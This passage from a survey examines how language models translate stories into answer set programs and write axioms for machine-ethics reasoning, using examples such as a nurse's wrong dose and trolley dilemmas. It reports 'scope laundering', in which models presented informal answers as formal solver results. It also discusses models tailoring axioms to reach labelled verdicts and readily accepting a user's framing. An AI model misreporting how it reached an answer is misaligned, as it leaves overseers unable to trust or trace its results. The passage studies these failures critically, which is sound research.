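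MoralDM's rules alone handled only eight of the 12 dilemmas. They failed on one about Israeli settlements because neither the hand-written facts nor the translated story included Israelis' view of the land as sacred. MoralDM still answered that dilemma correctly by analogy with others, such as one in which a nature preserve was sacred.

### A language model as the translator

Large language models removed the need for simplified English. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) gave GPT-3 a few worked examples and a list of permitted predicates. Given the list "pickup, drop, and go", GPT-3 turned the sentence "Max journeyed to the bathroom" into `go(Max, bathroom)`. An ASP solver then combined the facts with hand-written rules, including the event calculus rule that fluents persist.

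This combination answered 99.99% of the questions correctly on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks that include short stories about people moving around and carrying things. GPT-3 scored 80% alone and 86% when prompted to reason step by step. The separation also makes mistakes easier to trace. Yang and colleagues examined 108 answers that disagreed with the official ones on a test of spatial relations and found that the official answer was wrong in 107 cases.

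*Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming* (Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar system called STAR and applied it to questions about everyday physics, to arithmetic problems and to a chatbot that recommends restaurants. *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language* (Zeng, 2025) continues this work and still uses language models only to translate between text and logic.

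Later work shows how much prescribing the vocabulary helps. *Integrating Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models for Enhanced Structured Representation*, by Alviano, Grillo and colleagues, describes LLMASP, a 2025 system that prompts a language model for one predicate at a time. They tested it on descriptions of logic puzzles. When they prompted Llama 3.1 70B for facts without specifying a format, its F1 score was 0.13. Specifying the format raised the score to 0.84, and using the full system raised it to 0.98.

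Alviano, Grillo and colleagues (July 2026), in *Logic-Guided Data Extraction with Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models*, added conditions that determine which questions the system asks. For example, it asks which layer of a graph each node is in only if it has already found that the graph has layers. Without such conditions, the language model sometimes assigned nodes to layers that the text never mentioned.

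| System | Task | Language model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | answer questions about family relationships | GPT-3 | 363 of 400 correct |
| STAR, 2023 | answer questions about everyday physics | GPT-3, two sizes | 85% and 91% correct |
| STAR, 2023 | extract facts about restaurants | GPT-3 | 89% correct |
| LLMASP, 2025 | extract facts from puzzle descriptions | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | F1 of 0.81 and 0.98 |
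| Logic-guided extraction, 2026 | extract facts from four mixed kinds of puzzle | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B; GPT-OSS 120B | F1 of 0.84, 0.96 and 0.95 |

None of these are ethics tests. A moral story may have several defensible encodings, but each text in the 2025 puzzle tests had only one correct encoding because the researchers generated the text from a known set of facts.

A high F1 score can also hide errors that would matter in ethics. In the 2026 test on mixed puzzles, GPT-OSS 120B had an F1 score of 0.95 but extracted every fact correctly in only 56% of the texts. One wrong fact can reverse a moral verdict, as the one-fact changes to the trolley programs did. In the family stories, GPT-3 turned a sentence in which Watt and Celestine ask their mother something into `mother("Watt", "Celestine")`. A similar error in a report of a fight could record the victim as the attacker. GPT-3 is several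 generations old, and newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but better reading does not help where the text allows more than one encoding.

### The nurse and the wrong dose

Suppose an incident report contains the sentence "The nurse gave the patient the wrong dose." The moral rules are the two from the six-line bath program:

```
impermissible(A) :- act(A), causes(A, E), harm(E).
permissible(A) :- act(A), not impermissible(A).
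```

A language model could reasonably encode the sentence in any of these ways:

```
% as harming the patient
act(give_dose).   causes(give_dose, injury).   harm(injury).

% as an error
act(give_dose).   error(give_dose).

% as giving a drug with a bad effect
act(give_dose).   causes(give_dose, low_blood_pressure).
```

| Encoding | Verdict on giving the dose |
|---|---|
| Harming the patient | impermissible |
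| An error | permissible |
| A drug with a bad effect | permissible, unless a further line lists low blood pressure as a harm |

Encoding the sentence as an error is the most faithful choice, because the sentence mentions no injury or other effect. But neither rule refers to errors, so the program permits giving a patient the wrong dose. Encoding it as harming gives the verdict many readers would expect, but only because it adds an injury. The sentence would also be true if the nurse had given slightly too little of a mild painkiller and nothing had happened.

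An author could add a rule that errors are impermissible:

```
impermissible(A) :- act(A), error(A).
```

The program would then classify the nurse's action as wrong whether the nurse followed a misprinted label or did not bother to read the label. To distinguish these cases, the author would need a predicate for carelessness, and the language model would have to determine from the report whether the nurse was careless.

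Whoever prescribes the vocabulary therefore makes a moral choice before anyone extracts a fact. If the list offers only `helped` and `harmed`, the model has to judge the nurse in order to describe what happened. A list of drugs and amounts looks more neutral:

```
prescribed(patient, morphine, 5).
gave(nurse, patient, morphine, 50).
```

Two careful readers of a full report would probably agree on these lines, but the program now needs a hand-written axiom about what ten times the prescribed dose of morphine does to a patient. The predicates also don't record whether the nurse knew the prescribed dose, so no rule that uses only them can excuse an innocent mistake.

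Models do not always use only terms on the list. In the physics questions, GPT-3 sometimes used a property that was not listed, such as "smoke" instead of "heat", because the question mentioned smoke. If a model wrote `injured` where the rules expect `harm`, an ethics program that permits acts by default would permit an act that its rules were meant to prohibit.

Software can prevent this by restricting the model's output to a formal grammar. Grillo's *LLMASP* illustrates this with a grammar that only allows statements that Alice, Marco or Luca eats pasta, plays computer games or sleeps. Given a sentence about Alice eating pasta, the model returns "Alice eats pasta." But if the sentence were about Alice crying, the grammar would still allow only those three activities. Similarly, a grammar with only `helped` and `harmed` would force the model to choose one of them for the nurse's case, and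 the output would still look well formed. Allowing the answer "none", as one of LLMASP's prompts does, avoids a false classification but leaves the rules with nothing to apply to.

### Facts the report leaves out

To judge the nurse, a program needs a fact about what happened to the patient, which the sentence does not include. That fact has to come from a default, a person, the language model or a hand-written axiom.

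LLMASP gives the example of a shopping request, "I want three apples. Also add milk." The customer gives no quantity for the milk, so a hand-written default rule sets it to one, which is a sensible guess for shopping. The corresponding default for the nurse would be that a patient is unharmed unless the report mentions harm, which would favour the nurse and the hospital whenever reports are incomplete.

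If the user hasn't given the type of food or the price range, STAR's restaurant chatbot instead asks for it before making a recommendation. A program that reviews incident reports could likewise ask what happened to the patient. However, it would ask only about facts its author had listed as necessary, and the person answering might be the nurse under investigation.

A language model may also add the missing fact itself. It might assume an injury because stories about wrong doses usually involve one, much as the models in the 2026 tests assigned nodes to layers that the text did not mention. Alviano and colleagues count such additions as mistakes because they want only facts from the text. This makes the source of each fact clearer, but the nurse's program still encodes the wrong dose as an error and so gives permission.

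The 2026 system has another feature that would help. In one example, the text gives a layer three nodes but names only two, and a hand-written rule produces a warning about the mismatch. A similar rule could cover the nurse:

```
warning(no_outcome, A) :- error(A), not causes(A, _).
```

The rule produces a warning if the program contains an error but no effect of that error. A reviewer could then find out what happened before relying on the verdict. The author still has to anticipate which omissions matter, and this rule would not detect that the report omits whether the label was misprinted.

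### Blind and repeated extraction

Language models have an advantage over hand encoding because a tester can give the model the story and the vocabulary while withholding the ethical rules and the expected verdict. MoralDM's experimenters could not encode their stories blind in this way because they already knew the answers. The blinding works best with new stories, since a model's training data probably includes many discussions of the trolley problem, including what most people think of it.

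Extraction also takes little enough effort to use on many stories. MoralDM's evaluation covered 16 dilemmas, while the LLMASP dataset contains about 500 texts. Testers could therefore compare independent translations of hundreds of stories.

A tester can measure how much a verdict depends on the encoding by repeating the extraction. Suppose a tester obtains 20 encodings of the nurse sentence by varying the model, the prompt and the wording of the sentence. Nine describe harming, eight an error and three a drug with a bad effect. The encodings form 190 pairs, of which 36 + 28 + 3 = 67, or 35%, contain two encodings of the same kind. Eleven encodings lead to permission and nine to prohibition, so the verdicts agree in 55 + 36 = 91 pairs, or 48%, close to the 50% expected if each verdict were decided by a coin toss.

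Agreement on the verdict matters more here than agreement on the encoding, because two encodings may use different predicates without harm for that rule if they lead to the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, the tester can add sentences to the story one at a time and repeat the extraction after each. For example, if agreement rises sharply after adding that the patient needed intensive care, the missing outcome was the main cause of the disagreement.

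Repeated extraction tests need meaningful variation. Grillo ran each test ten times and got identical output every time, but had set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The result shows that the procedure is repeatable under fixed settings, but not whether another reader would describe the story the same way.

Changing only the output format can affect accuracy. On descriptions of scheduling problems, Grillo's accuracy was 45% when the model wrote its answers in JSON, a structured data format, and 28% when it wrote them as a simple table. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3 extracted facts more reliably when a predicate's name reflected the wording of the sentence, even if another predicate was logically equivalent.

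Models trained on similar text may share an assumption, so high agreement would not prove that an encoding is right. If all 20 encodings included a patient injury that is not in the report, the verdicts would still agree perfectly. Testers can check for this by asking the model to quote the words that support each fact, then having a person confirm that those words are in the report and mean what the fact requires.

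## Asking a language model to write the axioms

The program about the nurse needs an axiom about what ten times the prescribed dose of morphine does to a patient. In the extraction systems, a person has to write this axiom, although any large language model could describe the effects of a morphine overdose. If the model wrote the axioms as well as the facts, it could fill in the part of these programs that is most often incomplete.

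Since September 2025, researchers have published several systems in which a language model supplies rules. They tested these systems on puzzles, pictures, short stories, and the rules of debates and votes. The results therefore show how well models write logic programs, but are only indirect evidence of how well models would handle moral cases.

### Writing a program from its description

The GPT-3 system of 2023 answered questions with the help of rules that its authors wrote by hand for each kind of task. Two of those authors, Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, dropped the hand-written rules and had the model write the whole program. Their procedure is a loop:

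1. The model receives a problem in English, some general instructions and a short guide to ASP, and writes a complete program.
2. The solver clingo runs the program and returns its answer sets or an error message.
3. The model reads this output and either accepts the result or rewrites the program.
4. The loop stops when the model accepts a result or reaches the limit on revisions.

The instructions are the same for every task. Ishay and Lee tried five models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,000 problems, including logic grid puzzles, unusual Sudokus, planning tasks and questions about rules with exceptions. The models averaged 51.3% when they answered directly and 78.0% with the loop. Their first programs scored 54.6%, so most of the gain came from revision. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 93.9%.

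Another run of the loop used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a form of constraint solving based on classical, monotonic logic. On two versions of a set of questions about default rules, the ASP programs were right 93% and 84% of the time. The SMT programs scored 36% and 35%, barely better than guessing among three answers, because SMT has no direct way to express "unless somebody shows otherwise". Moral rules contain many such clauses, so this result favours ASP for ethics.

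However, most of these problems follow McCarthy's puzzle convention, in which the text mentions or implies everything that matters. A correct Sudoku program shows that a model can translate rules it is given into ASP, but it gives little evidence that the model can supply true axioms about bathrooms or hospitals.

*LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) comes closer to ethics because its programs contain permissions, prohibitions and obligations. Its method, genRTEC, produces rules for groups of interacting agents, such as traders in an online market or members taking a vote. The method uses the Run-Time Event Calculus, a version of the event calculus designed for fast streams of messages. A person briefly describes each concept in English, and the model translates the descriptions into rules without feedback from a solver.

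One of their examples is a formal debate. A debater who concedes a point becomes committed to it, unless the concession was out of order and somebody objected. This takes two rules, simplified here:

```
committed(P, Q) :- concede(P, Q), not out_of_order(P, Q).
committed(P, Q) :- concede(P, Q), not objection.
```

Kouvaras and colleagues compared the generated rules with hand-made ones in seven domains, including debates, votes and e-commerce, and report high predictive accuracy. But the norms came from the English descriptions. Correctly translating a rule against closing a ballot early does not involve judging whether the rule is fair, and it requires little background knowledge.

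### Working back from correct answers

A model can also revise its rules until they produce the known correct answers. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) gave each model an empty file, a solver and one hour to write a general program for answering questions about pictures or videos. The datasets' annotations supplied the facts about each scene and a logical form of each question, so the model had to write only the rules connecting them. It could run its program on 100 training examples and compare the program's answers with the correct ones. The team then scored the final program on 200 new examples.

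The table gives average accuracy over three runs for the four strongest models:

| Author of the rules | Simple shapes (CLEVR) | Photographs (GQA) | Videos of collisions (CLEVRER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% | 86.7% |
| People | 100% | 77.5% | no known program |

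Three of the models wrote better rules for the photographs than people had. GPT-5 scored 50.2% on the photographs with a single attempt and did worse after an hour of revision. Several smaller models failed almost completely, some because they never produced valid ASP.

These programs also need a rule for missing information. When asked whether a frisbee is yellow, the hand-written program answers "no" if it cannot derive "yes", even when the annotations don't give the frisbee's colour. A wrong "no" loses a mark in a picture quiz, but a similar rule about whether a patient consented could decide a moral case.

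Applying this method to ethics would require labelled verdicts, and the model could improve its score by choosing axioms that produce those verdicts. If its program permitted shoving the man off the footbridge, the model could add an axiom that shoving violates a right. This would automate the tailoring that MoralDM's developers tried to prevent.

*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) avoids this danger because its labels are answers to factual questions. Its system, LLM2LAS, uses Llama 3.3 70B to turn a story into facts and write the language bias. The learner ILASP then searches for rules that produce the right answers, and clingo applies them to new stories.

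In one example, John is carrying a football, picks up an apple and then a baseball, and drops the football. To work out what he is carrying, a program needs two domain axioms:

```
initiatedAt(carry(P, O), T)  :- happensAt(got(P, O), T).
terminatedAt(carry(P, O), T) :- happensAt(drop(P, O), T).
```

The rest of the reasoning uses general event calculus rules. The same method might learn the axiom about insulin that the care robot lacked if it were given stories with factual questions about medicine.

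The learned axioms still depend on the stories. If nobody in the stories steals anything, the program will conclude that John is still carrying an apple after a thief has taken it. The axioms also depend on the language bias, which specifies the predicates a rule may mention. Borroto and colleagues report that an earlier learner answered 99.68% of the questions in the same collection, bAbI, but required users to write the bias and some background knowledge by hand. In LLM2LAS the language model chooses the predicates, so it also determines which distinctions the program can learn.

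### Three ways for a generated axiom to fail

Suppose a model has to write axioms for a bath, and the text mentions that the bath has a drain that prevents it from overflowing. The correct line is `precondition(neg(drain), overflow).` The table shows three things that could go wrong:

| Failure | Generated line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not run | `precondition(neg(drain) overflow).` | the solver reports a syntax error |
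| The program misstates the text | `precondition(drain, overflow).` | the bath overflows only if it has a drain |
| The program adds a doubtful assumption | the correct line, plus `effect(overflow, injured(patient)).` | every overflow injures the patient |

Solver feedback almost eliminates programs that do not run. Ishay and Lee sorted the failed programs that four of their models wrote for the grid puzzles and Sudokus:

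| Fault in the final program | First attempt | After revisions |
|---|---|---|
| does not run | 360 | 18 |
| takes too long | 17 | 9 |
| has no answer set | 116 | 104 |
| has a wrong answer set | 117 | 127 |

The number of programs with a wrong answer set rose slightly. Ishay and Lee suggest that syntax errors had hidden other mistakes, which appeared once the programs ran. The totals may therefore undercount the misstatements that the loop corrected.

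Feedback can reveal a misstatement in two ways. If a puzzle has a solution but the program has no answer set, the program contains an error. If there is an answer set, the model can compare it with the text and may find a mistake, such as a bath flooding even though it has a drain. This comparison depends on the model because the solver is not given the text. Of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as correct, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3.

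Some misstatements show up only in particular cases. A model could merge the two debate rules into one, so that a concession counts only if it was in order *and* nobody objected. The program would run and give the right result in every debate that had neither an objection nor an out-of-order concession, but a frivolous objection would cancel a concession that was in order.

An ethics program can lack an answer set without being in error. The 2015 trolley program had none when the head counts were reversed, because it correctly forbade both available acts. A language model that had to revise the program until it produced an answer might improve it by adding the option of waiting. It might instead delete the prohibition on using a person as a means, and the solver would accept either change.

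The solver is almost no help in finding doubtful assumptions. It can detect when an added axiom contradicts the rest of the program, but nothing in a story about a tap and a drain contradicts the claim that every overflow injures the patient. A model checking the output against the text would find nothing to correct either, because the program runs and translates the text correctly.

### Assumptions that a contract leaves out

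The best evidence about added assumptions comes from law. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) paired each of a set of clauses from real non-disclosure agreements with a claim about what the agreement implies. The possible answers were that the clause entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

The dataset's original labels followed ordinary legal interpretation. Wang and colleagues relabelled examples according to strict logic, under which a clause entails a claim only if the claim follows without further assumptions. This moved 89 examples into the neutral group and 18 out of it.

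In one of these, an agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The claim is that confidential information may include something said aloud. Most readers would agree, but Wang and colleagues label the example neutral because counting speech as one of those forms requires a further assumption. Their two annotators, who had training in formal reasoning, agreed on 81% of the labels and mostly disagreed about whether a claim was entailed or neutral. So they too found it hard to determine which assumptions the text allowed.

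The team then asked five models to translate the clauses and claims into logic, and ran the results through the SMT solver Z3. If the code failed, the model received the error message and had up to three attempts to repair the code. The team also prompted the model to write out the assumptions that the legal context required.

| Model | Year | Code still invalid after repair | Wrong answers overall |
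|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2025 | 6.1% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 15.6% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2025 | 23.6% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 28.7% | 63.2% |

All of Claude's programs eventually ran, but about a quarter gave the wrong answer. The errors include misstatements, missing assumptions and added assumptions, which the study does not count separately. It gives examples of invented axioms. In one, the clause required the parties to return materials on request, and the claim was that the recipient could keep some information afterwards. The generated logic added permissions and obligations that survive the end of the agreement, none of which were in the clause.

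A stricter prompt would not fully solve this. If it forbade all unstated assumptions, the program could not derive that saying something discloses it, or that a morphine overdose is dangerous. Commonsense axioms are unstated assumptions, and people ask a model to write them because the text leaves them out. Someone therefore has to decide which assumptions are acceptable, since the text and the solver provide no way to determine this.

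### Why a model should not replace the solver

Wang and colleagues also gave the models the logical translations and asked them to get the answers by running the solver. All five scored higher than Z3 did on the same translations. Claude, for example, was right 83.0% of the time and Z3 74.5%. One could conclude that the solver is unnecessary.

But the models often reported answers that Z3 did not give when the researchers ran it. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because informal reasoning appears to be the result of a formal proof. It affected from 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when invalid programs are excluded. The reported answers may have been more accurate because the models used knowledge that was missing from the translation. In an ethics program, a reader could not trace such a verdict to lines in the program.

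Models are also unreliable at computing answer sets themselves. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems* introduced ASPBench, which tests 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on finished programs. On average, the models computed an exactly correct answer set for 23.2% of the artificial programs and 8.6% of a smaller collection of classic ones. When an otherwise correct answer set was missing one fact, they failed to detect the omission in 39% of cases. Newer models probably do better, but a solver computes the answer sets of such small programs exactly and with very little computation.

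The models also did better when the predicates' names were ordinary words, even random ones, than when they were labels such as `P1`. Renaming predicates, as in McDermott's test, doesn't change a solver's results, but a language model used in place of the solver might respond to the name `intentional_killing` instead of the rules that define it.

### Dilemmas taken from novels

The closest work on moral cases uses SMT instead of ASP. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) investigated whether training a language model to argue well would improve its moral judgement. For training material, they had a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, extract dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* and encode each one as a premise and two duties. Z3 then checked that each duty alone was compatible with the premise, but that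 both together were not. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

The check was meant to exclude stories with an easy compromise. But the extraction prompt includes the instruction that the duties "SHOULD be mutually exclusive when possible", with the suggestion to state one as X and the other as not X. If the model does this, the conflict is guaranteed before the solver runs, so the solver's result can't show that the characters in the novel had no way to honour both duties.

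The prompt's own example shows the problem. A man steals bread for a starving child, and the encoding, written here in plain words, is:

```
premise:      child_starving
              not has_legal_means
              bread_stolen
first duty:   if child_starving then bread_stolen
second duty:  not bread_stolen
```

This example would fail the paper's check because the premise includes the theft that the second duty forbids. Deleting `bread_stolen` from the premise fixes this, and Z3 should then accept the dilemma.

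If the story gave the man legal means to get food, he could buy the bread and there would be no dilemma. The encoding would still pass, because neither duty mentions legal means. The extractor's first duty requires stealing whenever a child is starving, which builds in the assumption that theft is the only way to help.

A better encoding would make the duty about feeding the child and add an axiom about how that can happen:

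```
premise:      child_starving
              not has_legal_means
              if child_fed then (bread_stolen or has_legal_means)
first duty:   if child_starving then child_fed
second duty:  not bread_stolen
```

This version produces a conflict only while the man has no legal way to feed the child. If he has one, he doesn't need to steal, and the check correctly finds no dilemma. The difference comes from a commonsense axiom that the original example left out.

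De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checks the encoding, not the story. They add that the encoding treats both duties as absolute, so it cannot express that saving a child outweighs a loaf of bread. The check may be good enough for filtering training material, and it did reject 29 candidates, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that a character faced an unavoidable conflict.

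The main experiment trained a smaller model, Gemma-4 4B, on the 156 dilemmas. It argued each one from five ethical perspectives and then judged its own arguments in pairs, with the winners earning a higher reward. These are the results on separate tests:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous case changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
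| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent, but its judgement did not improve. The study is limited to one small model and a single run per setup. The measured level of framing acceptance also depends heavily on the rater. A larger model confirmed the increase, but found framing acceptance in 54.3% of the replies before training and 58.6% after.

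The result is a reason not to treat the stability of generated axioms as evidence that they are true. A model could write the same wrong axioms every time someone reordered the facts of a story.

### Breadth, cost and inherited opinions

A language model's greatest advantage is its breadth of knowledge. If asked what could affect a running bath, it could list the overflow drain, a leaking plug, a seized tap and a second carer. Someone checking this list can delete irrelevant items more easily than they can think of missing ones. The 2015 trolley program might have included waiting, or shouting a warning, if work on it had begun with such a list.

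Variants are also cheap. Ishay and Lee paid about $3,800 for their core experiments, which included 15,000 runs of the full loop, so each run cost at most about 25 cents. At that price, a tester could have a model rewrite the axioms for hundreds of stories, including those with changes, such as the tray under the bath, that require editing existing lines.

A generated axiom, however, has no author who can explain the reasons for it. The model can produce an explanation, but it may not describe how the model arrived at the axiom. In the legal study, models presented answers as solver results when the solver had not produced them.

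An axiom may also contain a moral opinion in the form of a fact. Suppose a model lists the effects of treating a patient who has refused:

```
effect(treat, neg(dignity(patient))).
```

If dignity is on the list of rights, the 2015 program's rules forbid the treatment as bad in itself, whatever it achieves. A language model could pick up this view from writing about medical ethics and present it alongside the drug's effects. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that the dilemmas they extracted from novels may reflect the views on class, gender and religion found in those novels.

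Programmers also have opinions and leave their choices unexplained, as with the way unchanged patients were counted in the 2017 medical program. But different programmers are likely to make different mistakes, whereas if many of them used one popular model, the same opinion could end up in hundreds of programs.

The wording of a prompt can also change the results. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues added four randomly chosen examples to the untrained model's prompt, its measured acceptance of the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 81.4%. The experiment concerned advice rather than axioms, but a model that accepts a user's framing so readily might also write axioms that suit whoever tells the story. For example, if the nurse's manager wrote the incident report, the axioms might describe the wrong dose as carelessness.

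Because of these weaknesses, generated axioms are more useful as proposals for a person to review than as axioms to use unchecked. The reviewer can quickly accept an axiom about drains and spend more time on one about dignity.

### Writing the axioms blind

Blind translation, proposed earlier for the facts of a story, could be extended to the axioms:

1. Researchers fix the ethical rules, the list of rights and a vocabulary for events and fluents. They give the models only the vocabulary and the story.
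2. Several models from different developers write the initial situation, the available acts and the domain axioms, each with a few differently worded prompts.
3. The solver returns syntax errors for repair, but no verdicts.
4. People who have not seen the ethical rules review every line. They mark it as stated in the story, as common knowledge, as disputable or as false, and remove the false lines.
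5. The researchers add the ethical rules, run all the programs and compare the verdicts.

Comparing verdicts could reveal errors like the one-fact changes to the 2015 trolley program. One model might leave out the line that removes the train after a crash, and the program would then permit the push. Another might write that throwing the switch kills the man directly, and the program would then forbid the switch. Reviewers could accept every line in both descriptions, so the problem would show up only when the verdicts were compared.

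When verdicts differ, the researchers need to find which lines cause the difference. For contracts, Wang and colleagues suggest having a solver find the smallest set of extra axioms that would change the answer, then having a lawyer decide whether to accept them. The same method could reduce a disagreement about the trolley problem to one question, such as whether throwing a switch is itself a killing.

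As with extracted facts, agreement among the models would not prove the axioms right. A few axioms written by people who are also unaware of the rules would help, as would some stories whose verdict ought to change.

The trolley and medical programs use axioms written by their own programmers, who knew the ethical rules. The MedEthEx, GenEth and care robot developers did not run a check of this kind either. The literature is scattered, so someone may have run one on another ASP or event calculus ethics system. Each step is feasible, since Higuera Ruiz and colleagues had nine models write rules for the same tasks, and Wang and colleagues had a logician settle disputes about what a text implies.
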